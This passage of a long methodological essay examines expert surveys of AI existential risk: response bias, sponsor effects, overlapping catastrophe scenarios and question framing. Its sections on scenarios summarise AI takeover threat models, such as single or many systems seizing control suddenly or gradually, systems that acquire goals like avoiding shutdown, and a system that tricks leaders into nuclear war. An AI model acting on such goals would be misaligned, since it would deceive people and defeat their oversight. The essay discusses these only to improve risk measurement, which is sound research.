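Skipping also widens the worst-case ranges. The published summary doesn't say how many people answered for each scenario. If 60 of the 75 respondents answered for one scenario, 75 of a possible 135 answers would be missing, and a mean of 16% among those 60 would be consistent with a mean anywhere from 7% to 63% across all 135. *Skip sequencing* analyses surveys in which an opening question, much like the one-hour rule, decides who gets a follow-up, and finds that the uncertainty grows with non-response at both stages.

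An organiser could reasonably argue that someone who has spent ten minutes on a scenario isn't an expert on it, so their blank isn't missing data. But each scenario then has its own population of experts, and differences between the scenarios' averages partly reflect differences between those populations. Organisers who use this rule should at least record why each answer is blank, publish the number of answers for each scenario, and repeat the comparison using only the people who answered for every scenario.

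### What ESPAI's organisers checked

With a response rate of 15%, worst-case ranges for ESPAI are almost useless. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but the worst-case range for everyone the survey reached is 6% to 91%. The organisers instead tried to stop opinions from affecting who replied, then looked for signs of such an effect.

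Grace and colleagues told invitees that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders, and paid $50 for what they estimated was 16 minutes' work. They first tested the payment on 5% of the list, alongside an unpaid group of the same size. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so they offered payment to everyone. Payment is a sensible precaution because it gives people a reason to answer that has nothing to do with their views on AI. The team also cites an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Their own response rate of 15% is therefore normal for a survey of this size, but the results could still be biased.

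Item non-response was low. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. That would be roughly 500 people, or 3% of non-respondents, so nearly everyone who didn't take part decided without seeing the questions, although some will have known the survey from earlier years or followed the invitation's links to past editions.

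Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as invitees in general, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. The low response from Asia would tend to lower the survey's estimate of extinction risk, whereas critics feared that non-response had raised it. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of extinction of 10%, versus 5% for those from North America and Europe. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but were only about a tenth of the sample.

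Earlier surveys had similar results. In the 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited. The 2016 edition of ESPAI had a 21% response rate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which describes that edition, compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics it measured, but not from others.

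Those other characteristics are the greater concern, because employer and citations, which affected who replied in 2023, had little to do with the answers. Academics and people in industry gave the same median estimate for extinction, and citation counts made no significant difference to when people expected machines to outperform humans at every task. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of such machines tended to give higher estimates, but nobody can look up how much a non-respondent has thought about them.

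AI Impacts therefore checked it among the respondents. Those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. Someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, so people with a prior commitment to AI safety can't be what holds the median at 5%. The respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. (Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this second group put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, but another of their tables gives people who had thought more a median of 5% for that outcome. Both can't be true of the same people, so the extinction medians are the safer guide.)

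This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether the survey is missing people who find the questions silly, including those who have never thought much about them. AI Impacts argues that only a massive bias could explain the results, but a smaller one could explain the median. About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, or odds of 1.37 to 1. Selective replies change these odds in the same way as selective entry to a field. The odds among respondents equal the odds among invitees multiplied by the reply rate of the worried and divided by the reply rate of the others.

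If 17.3% of the worried and 12.7% of the others replied, a ratio of about 1.37, the invitees would be split evenly between the two groups. Any larger difference would put the true median below 5%, and the gap in reply rates between industry and everyone else was larger than that. It would take a much larger difference to explain the minority with higher estimates. For the 38% who gave an estimate of at least 10% to represent only 10% of invitees, they would need to have been more than five times as likely to reply as everyone else.

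### The complaint about sponsors

Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 edition, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Many supporters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible, regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought these links had influenced the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions because he felt that many of them took the point of view of people who expect doom. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but regretted it, partly because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

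Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, didn't take part either, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and those keen to be heard. Refusals like hers bias the results only if busy people hold different opinions from those who respond, whereas refusals like Dietterich's bias them directly.

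AI Impacts replied that it has easily found funding for this kind of work, so it has little incentive to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then reintroduce the bias to please the funder. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that her colleagues' views on existential risk vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments.

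This is a convincing answer to a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't deal with invitees who recognise the sponsor and delete the email, or with sincere people who choose questions that reflect their own worries. AI Impacts has some evidence on the first problem. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford, MIRI and AI Impacts, and some with none, and all got response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she was also changing other parts of the invitation. Similar rates also don't show that the same sort of people replied each time, because a MIRI logo could attract some worried researchers and put off about as many sceptics.

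In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people used it, two of whom wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. As a better test, AI Impacts suggests offering some invitees much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If people who respond only for the larger payment give different answers, the people still missing probably differ too.

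### Checks that fail in a field of a few hundred

Most of these methods need a large population of people who don't know the surveyor. Researchers in AI safety and governance often do, and can guess the topic from the surveyor's name, so a vague invitation often won't hide it. A pilot group of 5% of the 2020 list would have had only seven people. Organisers also can't compare respondents with people who have thought little about the subject, because they invite people for having thought about it. The nearest equivalent would be to compare those who have studied a particular scenario with those who haven't, but the one-hour rule removed the answers needed for this.

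The organisers know whom they invited, so they could in principle compare respondents with non-respondents. But with 75 respondents and 60 non-respondents, a difference of up to about 17 percentage points in, for example, the share who work on governance could be due to chance. The comparison also requires knowing who replied, and 32 of the 75 respondents gave no affiliation. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, had the same problem with its 53 replies. Invitations were spread about evenly across research areas but replies were not, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own areas. Some recipients may also have forwarded the survey to people who were not on the invitation list.

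Individual survey links identify who has replied, but they may also make people less frank. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an early survey of several small groups of experts, could be answered only through unique links. One respondent to the 2020 scenario survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, for fear of making themselves or the community look weird. Tables that break down answers by employer and type of work could also reveal what individuals said, because some cells will contain only one person.

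A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* suspected that people with high estimates were overrepresented. Bensinger's survey had reached people on different dates, so he also compared response rates by date and found them nearly the same: about 30% for those who received it on 3–4 May, 29% for 10 May and 28% for 15–17 May. Having less time to answer evidently made little difference. But these rates count only respondents who named an employer. There were 27 of them among roughly 117 invitees, or 23%, which is below all three rates, so some invitees must be missing from the comparison, perhaps those at DeepMind, where nobody declared an affiliation. Even equal response rates wouldn't show that the people who replied thought like those who didn't. Comparing answers given before and after a reminder would have been more informative, since people who need a reminder are probably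 more like those who never reply.

Following up with people who didn't answer is the most useful thing an organiser can do in a field this small. In a survey of 135 people, each additional reply narrows the worst-case range by 0.74 points, without any assumptions. If 20 of the 60 non-respondents had answered a single follow-up question about their probability for "Superintelligence", the range for its mean would have shrunk from 44 points to 30, and the organisers would have had some direct evidence of whether non-respondents think differently. Someone outside the field could collect the replies and pass on only the combined figures, so that nobody who knows the respondents would see an individual answer.

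## Writing scenarios that do not overlap

Even with a 100% response rate, the results could mislead if people with the same expectations put the same catastrophe under different options. In the 2020 scenario survey, the shares for the six options can add up to 100% only if the options cover every possible catastrophe and no catastrophe fits more than one. The "Other scenarios" option covered any catastrophe the other options left out, but preventing overlap is much harder.

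When the options cover everything, a simple rule holds for any one respondent:

sum of the probabilities of all options = average number of options that a catastrophe fits

If every catastrophe fits exactly one option, the probabilities of the options add up to 100%. Suppose a respondent thinks that 30% of catastrophes would be takeovers without a war, 40% would be wars without a takeover, and 30% would be both. Their probabilities are then 60% for takeover and 70% for war, which add up to 130%. To bring the total down to 100%, they have to decide how to count the catastrophes that are both. Takeover is more likely, by 60% to 40%, if they count them all as takeovers, but war is more likely, by 70% to 30%, if they count them all as wars.

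Two respondents with these beliefs could make opposite choices, and the survey would record a 30-point disagreement about takeover where none exists. Each would be 15 points from the mean of their answers. In 2020 the average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option. If mixed cases are this common, differences in classification could therefore produce much of the observed disagreement.

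If some respondents counted mixed cases under every option that fitted, the overlap would also push their totals above 100%. This double counting could explain why the 2020 means total more than 100%, but so could skipped answers. The organisers could tell the two apart by adding up the answers of people who gave an estimate for all six options.

### The five scenarios of 2020, pair by pair

The five scenarios form ten pairs that could overlap, and Clarke and colleagues wrote exclusions into two of the descriptions. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" excludes cases where "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs, which prevents overlap in two pairs. Misuse excludes catastrophes caused by misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI, which prevents most of the overlap between misuse and war. The description of war also helps separate it from some of the other scenarios,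 because it requires deliberate human action to be the proximate cause, the last step that led to the catastrophe.

| Pair | What the wording settles | A case it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" and Part 1 | Mixed cases count as "Superintelligence" | None |
| Part 2 and Part 1 | Mixed cases count as Part 2 | None |
| War and misuse | Mixed cases count as war if the war would not have happened without AI | In a war that would have happened anyway, one side kills everyone with an AI-designed pathogen |
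| "Superintelligence" and Part 2 | One AI system or several | Many systems seek influence, then one quickly outgrows the rest and takes control |
| "Superintelligence" and war | War needs human action as the last step | A hostile system tricks leaders into a nuclear war and rules what is left |
| Part 2 and war | War needs human action as the last step | Influence-seeking systems take control while two states are fighting |
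| Part 1 and war | War needs human action as the last step | Military systems that chase easily measured targets draw two states into a fatal war |
| "Superintelligence" and misuse | Nothing | A group deliberately builds a system to take over the world |
| Part 2 and misuse | Nothing | An AI-enabled cyberattack sets off the collapse in which AI systems take control |
| Part 1 and misuse | Nothing | A dictator deliberately hands government to systems that maximise reported satisfaction |

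The war and misuse scenarios overlap because of a small difference in wording. The misuse clause depends on whether the *war* would have happened without AI, while the war scenario depends on whether the *catastrophe* would have. A war over an old border dispute that becomes a catastrophe because of AI therefore fits both scenarios.

Some of these cases are part of the original stories. In Part 2 of Christiano's essay, the catastrophe probably comes when society is unusually vulnerable, such as during a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack.

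The organisers knew that overlap was a problem, but the questionnaire's testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. The organisers would make a change one tester wanted, and the next would ask for the earlier version back.

### A race that fits three options

Suppose two states race to build AI for their armed forces. Each fears falling behind, so both deploy systems before they have finished testing them. Fighting breaks out. In the confusion, systems on both sides that had learned to seek influence stop taking orders, and humans never regain control.

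A respondent who focuses on how the story ends will choose Part 2, since several influence-seeking AI systems take over. One who focuses on what made the takeover possible may choose war. The rule about proximate causes counts against this, but the respondent could fairly answer that leaders made the last deliberate decision when they sent untested weapons into battle. Someone who blames the race for everything that followed will choose "other scenarios", because none of the named options describes a race.

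Some researchers would blame race dynamics, or something like them, for most AI catastrophes. Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural", like climate change. He points out that even Yudkowsky's stories involve race dynamics and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners on safety. On this view, a catastrophe can be both structural and a takeover, so respondents cannot sensibly divide 100% between the two.

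Other lists have the same problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews earlier classifications. One separates malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, but the story above involves a race, organisations that skip their tests and AI systems that go rogue. Another separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and the story fits at least three of those.

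### Takeover stories that differ in several ways at once

Scenarios would be easier to separate if they differed in only one respect. In 2021 one of the survey's organisers and a colleague compared seven well-known takeover stories and found that three variables were enough to distinguish them. The first is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or grow gradually. The second is whether one AI system takes over or many do. The third is where the bad goals come from. In "outer misalignment", developers train a system on the wrong objective and it learns that objective. In "inner misalignment", the system picks up an unrelated goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown.

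| Story | Speed | Systems in control | Type of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" (the 2020 survey's "Superintelligence") | Sudden | One | Outer or inner |
| "Flash economy" | Sudden | Several | Outer |
| "What failure looks like", Part 1 | Gradual | Many | Outer, with objectives fairly close to what people want |
| "Another (outer) alignment failure story" | Gradual | Many | Outer, with objectives somewhat further off |
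| "Production Web" | Gradual | Many | Outer, with a crude objective such as maximum output |
| "What failure looks like", Part 2 | Gradual | Many | Inner |
| "Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage" | Gradual | One | Outer or inner |

If each variable has two values, there are eight combinations. The seven stories cover all of them except a sudden takeover by several systems with inner misalignment. The three takeover stories in the 2020 survey cover only four of the eight. A respondent who expected several systems to take over suddenly, or one system to pull ahead gradually, had no matching option.

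The survey's short descriptions were looser than the stories behind them, so a respondent might have stretched one to fit a scenario it wasn't meant to cover. "Superintelligence" specified one system and a quick rise but not how the system's goals became hostile. Part 2 specified several systems and an accident in training but no speed, and Part 1 specified neither speed nor a definite number of systems. Respondents could also differ over which details had to hold, such as whether a takeover that lasted five years still counted as "Superintelligence". That name was also ambiguous because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, and Clarke and colleagues later thought it was probably a mistake to use the title for only one of them.

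This also makes differences between answers hard to interpret. Someone who gives 30% to "Superintelligence" and 10% to Part 2 may expect one system to take over rather than many, or may expect a sudden jump in capabilities. The distinction matters because a gradual takeover is more likely to cause smaller accidents first, which people could learn from.

### What went into "other scenarios"

At least a few of the "other" scenarios respondents described in their comments were explicitly variations on "Superintelligence" or on one of the two parts of "What failure looks like", so the high median for "other scenarios" doesn't mean that respondents gave 20% to entirely new kinds of catastrophe. The named takeover scenarios had about half of the total probability and "other scenarios" had a quarter, so takeover of every kind had between a half and three quarters, probably closer to a half.

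"Other scenarios" also had to cover catastrophes that come from too little AI, because the survey's broad definition included them but none of the named scenarios did. Even the war scenario requires developments in AI to have contributed.

A reader of the LessWrong copy objected to combining the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. The two risks call for very different actions, so the same probability could support shutting down AI research or spending more on it. Clarke and colleagues replied that the combination seemed reasonable to them because humanity could have avoided both kinds of catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They added that they had wanted to know only what respondents thought would go wrong, not what to do about it.

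This is a fair defence of the overall-risk question. It works less well for the scenarios, because how respondents read the definition changes every share. Suppose a respondent ignores failures to use AI and gives each named scenario 15% and "other" 25%. If they then decide that such failures make up a fifth of all catastrophes under the definition, each named scenario falls to 12% and "other" rises to 40%, even though their view of takeover or war has not changed. Nobody knows how many respondents in 2020 counted such cases.

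### Harm that builds up gradually

A question about which scenario caused a catastrophe assumes that it had one main cause. In the conventional picture, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), a superintelligent AI system causes a sudden event that kills humanity or permanently curtails its potential. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". She contrasts this picture with an accumulative route, in which smaller harms that don't look existential, usually discussed as ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

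For example, AI-generated disinformation might weaken trust in governments for years while automated cyberattacks wear down banks and power grids. A crisis that society would once have survived could then destroy it. If that crisis is a war, someone who shares Ord's view will probably choose war. Someone who thinks the long decline mattered more might choose "other scenarios", or Part 1, in which people also lose influence gradually, with no clear point of no return. But Part 1 requires AI systems with the wrong goals, and this society could collapse even if every AI system did what its user asked.

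The usual test for a cause is whether the outcome would have occurred without it, and this test can't single out one cause when several were necessary. The survey's war scenario uses a test of this kind, requiring that no catastrophe would have occurred without developments in AI. If society collapsed only because disinformation, cyberattacks and war came together, each would pass the test and count fully as a cause. A respondent could still divide 100% among them by judging how much each contributed, but the percentages would measure importance rather than probability.

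### The 2025 Delphi study

Writing a longer list of narrower risks may not reduce overlap, because the number of pairs that could overlap grows much faster than the list. A list of 24 risks has 276 pairs. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a list of this length in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

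The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people, either experts from its own database or colleagues whom participants nominated, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through professional networks or a public form where people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

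Participants rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause in the next five years. For physical harm, the levels were:

1. Negligible: minor injuries at most.
2. Minor: more serious injuries but no deaths.
3. Substantial: 1 to 99 casualties.
4. Severe: up to a million deaths.
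5. Catastrophic: more than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence.

The scale had similar levels for nine other kinds of harm. A financial loss of $100 billion, global democratic collapse, or a total surveillance state also counted as catastrophic. Most catastrophes in this sense would be much less severe than an existential catastrophe.

If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

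| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

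The order of the scenarios is uncertain because all their intervals overlap, and it also depends on the measure. AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones had a higher estimated chance of causing a catastrophe (about 17%) than false information did, but a lower average severity.

Saeri and colleagues discuss the overlap between the first two risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, and "weapons and cyberattacks" covers what people do with them. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They also note that the taxonomy they borrowed put each documented risk under the most relevant heading without treating the headings as mutually exclusive. In the study's supplement, however, they describe the taxonomy as designed to be mutually exclusive. They also say there that experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate, but the bioweapon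 example shows that the first two were not clearly distinct.

The race between two states fits at least five of the 24 risks: competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, AI systems in conflict with human goals, and interactions between multiple AI systems. If an expert thought this story had a 5% chance of happening and that nothing else could cause a catastrophe, they would give each of the five risks 5%, and the sum would be 25%.

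The first takeaway in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, is that 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Adding 18 risks at 10% gives 180%, which is impossible for the chance that at least one occurs. If they were independent, that chance would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or about 85%. If the risks were mostly different descriptions of the same few catastrophes, it could be as low as about 21.5%, the highest figure in the table. The published estimates are compatible with both. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading a high overall probability into them, since they didn't assess the joint probability and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

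Overlap also obscures which risks worried the experts most. When the team asked all the experts to pick their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Large-scale disinformation got 22.1%, and the closely related loss of a shared sense of reality got 21.6%. The share of experts who picked at least one of those two could be anywhere from 22.1% to 43.7%, so if the list had merged them, the combined item might have ranked first.

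The count of 18 also depends on the severity scale. The team treats 10% as a convenient reference level and says that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. During testing, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, including one that required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

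### Four ways to handle mixed cases

Clarke tried to produce a better classification in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022), but didn't consider the result fully satisfying or decisive. Survey organisers may do better to accept that some catastrophes fit more than one scenario and decide in advance how to count them.

**A decision tree.** The organiser replaces the list with a series of yes/no questions. The first could be whether AI systems with goals people do not want end up making the most important decisions. If so, the next question is whether a single system is in control. If not, the next is whether people deliberately used AI to cause the harm and, if they did, whether they did it in a war. Every catastrophe follows exactly one path, so the five endpoints can't overlap. The organiser multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a respondent gives a 60% chance of takeover,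 and a 40% chance that a single system is in control if one happens, the probability of a takeover by one system is 24%.

This tree needs four answers, no more than respondents would give if they divided 100% among five options. But respondents already have to imagine that a catastrophe has happened, and each further question adds another assumption to keep in mind. The order of the questions also determines how mixed cases are classified. The race story counts as a takeover here because the tree starts with takeover, but it would count as a war if the tree started with war.

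In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build the trees themselves, as simplified networks of forecasting questions about AI risk. This can produce questions that the organisers would have missed, but it takes much more of the experts' time.

**Features instead of stories.** Respondents could estimate the chance of each feature of a takeover, such as that it is sudden or that one system is in control. Each question is simple, and nobody has to decide which story a case belongs to. But the answers usually don't determine the chance of a combination of features. If someone gives a sudden takeover 50% and a single system 50%, the chance of a sudden takeover by a single system could be anything from 0% to 50%. For three yes/no features, a respondent would have to give seven numbers to specify the chances of all eight combinations, compared with three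 for the features alone.

In the comments on the 2020 results, a researcher described a survey of this kind that he had planned, with three or four possible values for each feature. Without likelihood ratings to narrow them down, there were tens of millions of possible combinations. (Twelve features with four values each give about 17 million.) He also said the questions had been hard to write.

**Multiple membership.** The organiser can drop the requirement that answers add up to 100% and ask how likely a catastrophe would be to fit each description. This is the easiest method for respondents, who can count the race story under both Part 2 and war. The total also becomes informative, since 130% means the average catastrophe fits 1.3 descriptions. But the answers are no longer shares, so they can't show how the risk divides between routes. Respondents also no longer have to lower one answer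 when they raise another, which makes it easier to give everything a high number. To find out which scenarios overlap, the organiser would also have to ask about pairs, which would add ten questions for five scenarios.

**A rule for mixed cases.** The 2020 exclusions applied to particular pairs of scenarios. Under a general rule, respondents could choose the scenario that was under way when recovery became impossible. They would have only one more sentence to read, but they might disagree about when that moment came, and an accumulative catastrophe may not have one. A fixed order of priority is easier to apply, since respondents choose the highest scenario on the list that fits. It settles all ten pairs, but it assigns every mixed case to the scenario nearer the top.

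For a survey of about a hundred busy researchers, a fixed order seems the best choice if the organisers publish it and add one question: "What percentage of the catastrophes you considered would fit more than one of these scenarios?" The answer sets an upper limit on the effect of the order. If a respondent says 10%, a different order could move their figure for any scenario by at most 10 points. If the typical answer is 40%, a difference of a few points between scenarios means very little.

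## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

Experts with the same opinions can give different answers when the question is worded differently or has a different answer format. Psychologists call this a framing effect if the versions ask about the same thing. Organisers can measure it with a split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold similar views, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the questions. ESPAI has included such comparisons since 2016 and supplies most of the evidence on framing effects in AI risk surveys.

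### A part rated more likely than the whole

In 2023 each ESPAI respondent got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named or the period they covered. Grace and colleagues report these results, along with those for the two versions they had also used in 2022:

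| Cause and period | Edition | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

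If humanity dies out because people can't control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. The second question therefore covers only some of the catastrophes that the first one covers, and a part can't be more probable than the whole:

P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI advances)

Nobody saw both questions, so no individual respondent broke this rule. But if everyone's opinions obeyed it, the means and medians of two randomly chosen groups would obey it too, apart from chance. In both years, the means and medians broke the rule.

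The medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. People mostly answer in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until half of them give 10% or more, then jumps to 10%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 47% of those asked the general question gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about control. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was bigger, but only about 150 people answered each question, so it could have been chance. There is probably a real difference of a few points, which is much smaller than the medians suggest.

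Several things could explain the higher estimates on the control question. It describes how the catastrophe would happen, which makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the early 1980s that people often rate a detailed story as more likely than a more general one that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may instead have taken the loss of control as given and estimated how likely it was to end in extinction, a conditional probability that could easily be higher. The phrase "future AI advances" could also bring medical research and other benefits to mind. It isn't possible to tell from the published answers which of these explanations apply.

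Tim van Erven complained to Scientific American that ESPAI didn't specify how extinction would happen. The control question partly addresses this, and respondents gave higher estimates for it. Adding detail makes a question clearer but may also make the event seem more likely, so organisers of scenario surveys should describe every scenario in about equal detail.

AI Impacts uses the same rule about parts and wholes to defend its headline result. If respondents put 5% on a catastrophe within 100 years, or on a narrower version of the problem, they must put at least 5% on the general risk. The reasoning is sound. But applied to the control question, it implies a general risk of at least 10%, while respondents asked about that risk said 5%.

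The mean answer to the 100-year version was at least below the mean for the version with no time limit, as it should be, with a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Taken literally, this puts nearly nine tenths of the risk in the next century. That is reasonable for people who expect very capable AI within decades, but respondents who paid little attention to the time limit would give much the same answers.

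All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts wanted to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people survive, but concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments. AI Impacts adds that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, which matters a lot in a survey about causes. Organisers could avoid the problem by asking for the probability of the combined outcome and then what share of that probability respondents assign to extinction.

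### One number, or five that add up to 100%

The largest format effect in ESPAI's risk questions may come from a comparison that Grace and colleagues didn't set up as an experiment. In an earlier question, almost every respondent also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the extremely bad outcome averaged 9%. The three direct questions, answered by nearly all of the same people, averaged about 17% between them.

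On the face of it, the 9% should be the higher figure, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes the machines that most people worry about. The question does exclude the possibility that weaker AI destroys humanity before such machines exist, but that would have to be a large share of the risk to explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that people who must divide 100% among outcomes have to take probability from good ones to give it to bad ones, while people who type a single number don't have to compare it with anything.

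The choice of format also affects the trend that the survey series shows. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A reader who saw only the first result could conclude that researchers had become much less worried.

The December 2024 edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, could mislead readers in the other direction. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. This is presumably the undated 10% that Globaia cites. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023. Opinion had shifted by only a few points, but that was enough to move the median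 from one round number to the next.

The 2020 scenario survey also asked people to divide 100% among scenarios, so multiplying its shares by an overall risk figure combines the two formats. If the overall figure is 9% in one format and 17% in another, a scenario with a 20% share has an absolute risk of 1.8% or 3.4%.

### When machines can do everything

A much larger gap appears in ESPAI's forecasts of dates. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would be possible, meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gave each a 50% chance:

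| Edition | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues found the gap between the two forecasts surprising and don't know what causes it. They point out that the questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have associated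 occupations, more than tasks, with physical work, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

A third method gives some reason to trust the earlier dates more. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had progressed toward human-level performance since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the direct forecast of 24 years for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. However, the extrapolation assumes a steady pace, and each area of AI research covers only part of human work.

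Even with the same definition, the answer format can move a forecast by many years. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until each. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability for each. In 2023 the first group forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second group within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

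These dates also depend partly on how the answers are analysed. Analysts first fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Some of the difference between the formats could therefore come from the curve fitting.

Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw a definition with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers were practically the same as the other half's (p = 0.564), and with over 1,300 respondents a sizeable effect would have shown up. The extra example barely changed the question's meaning, whereas asking about occupations may have led people to imagine a different event.

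### One chance in how many?

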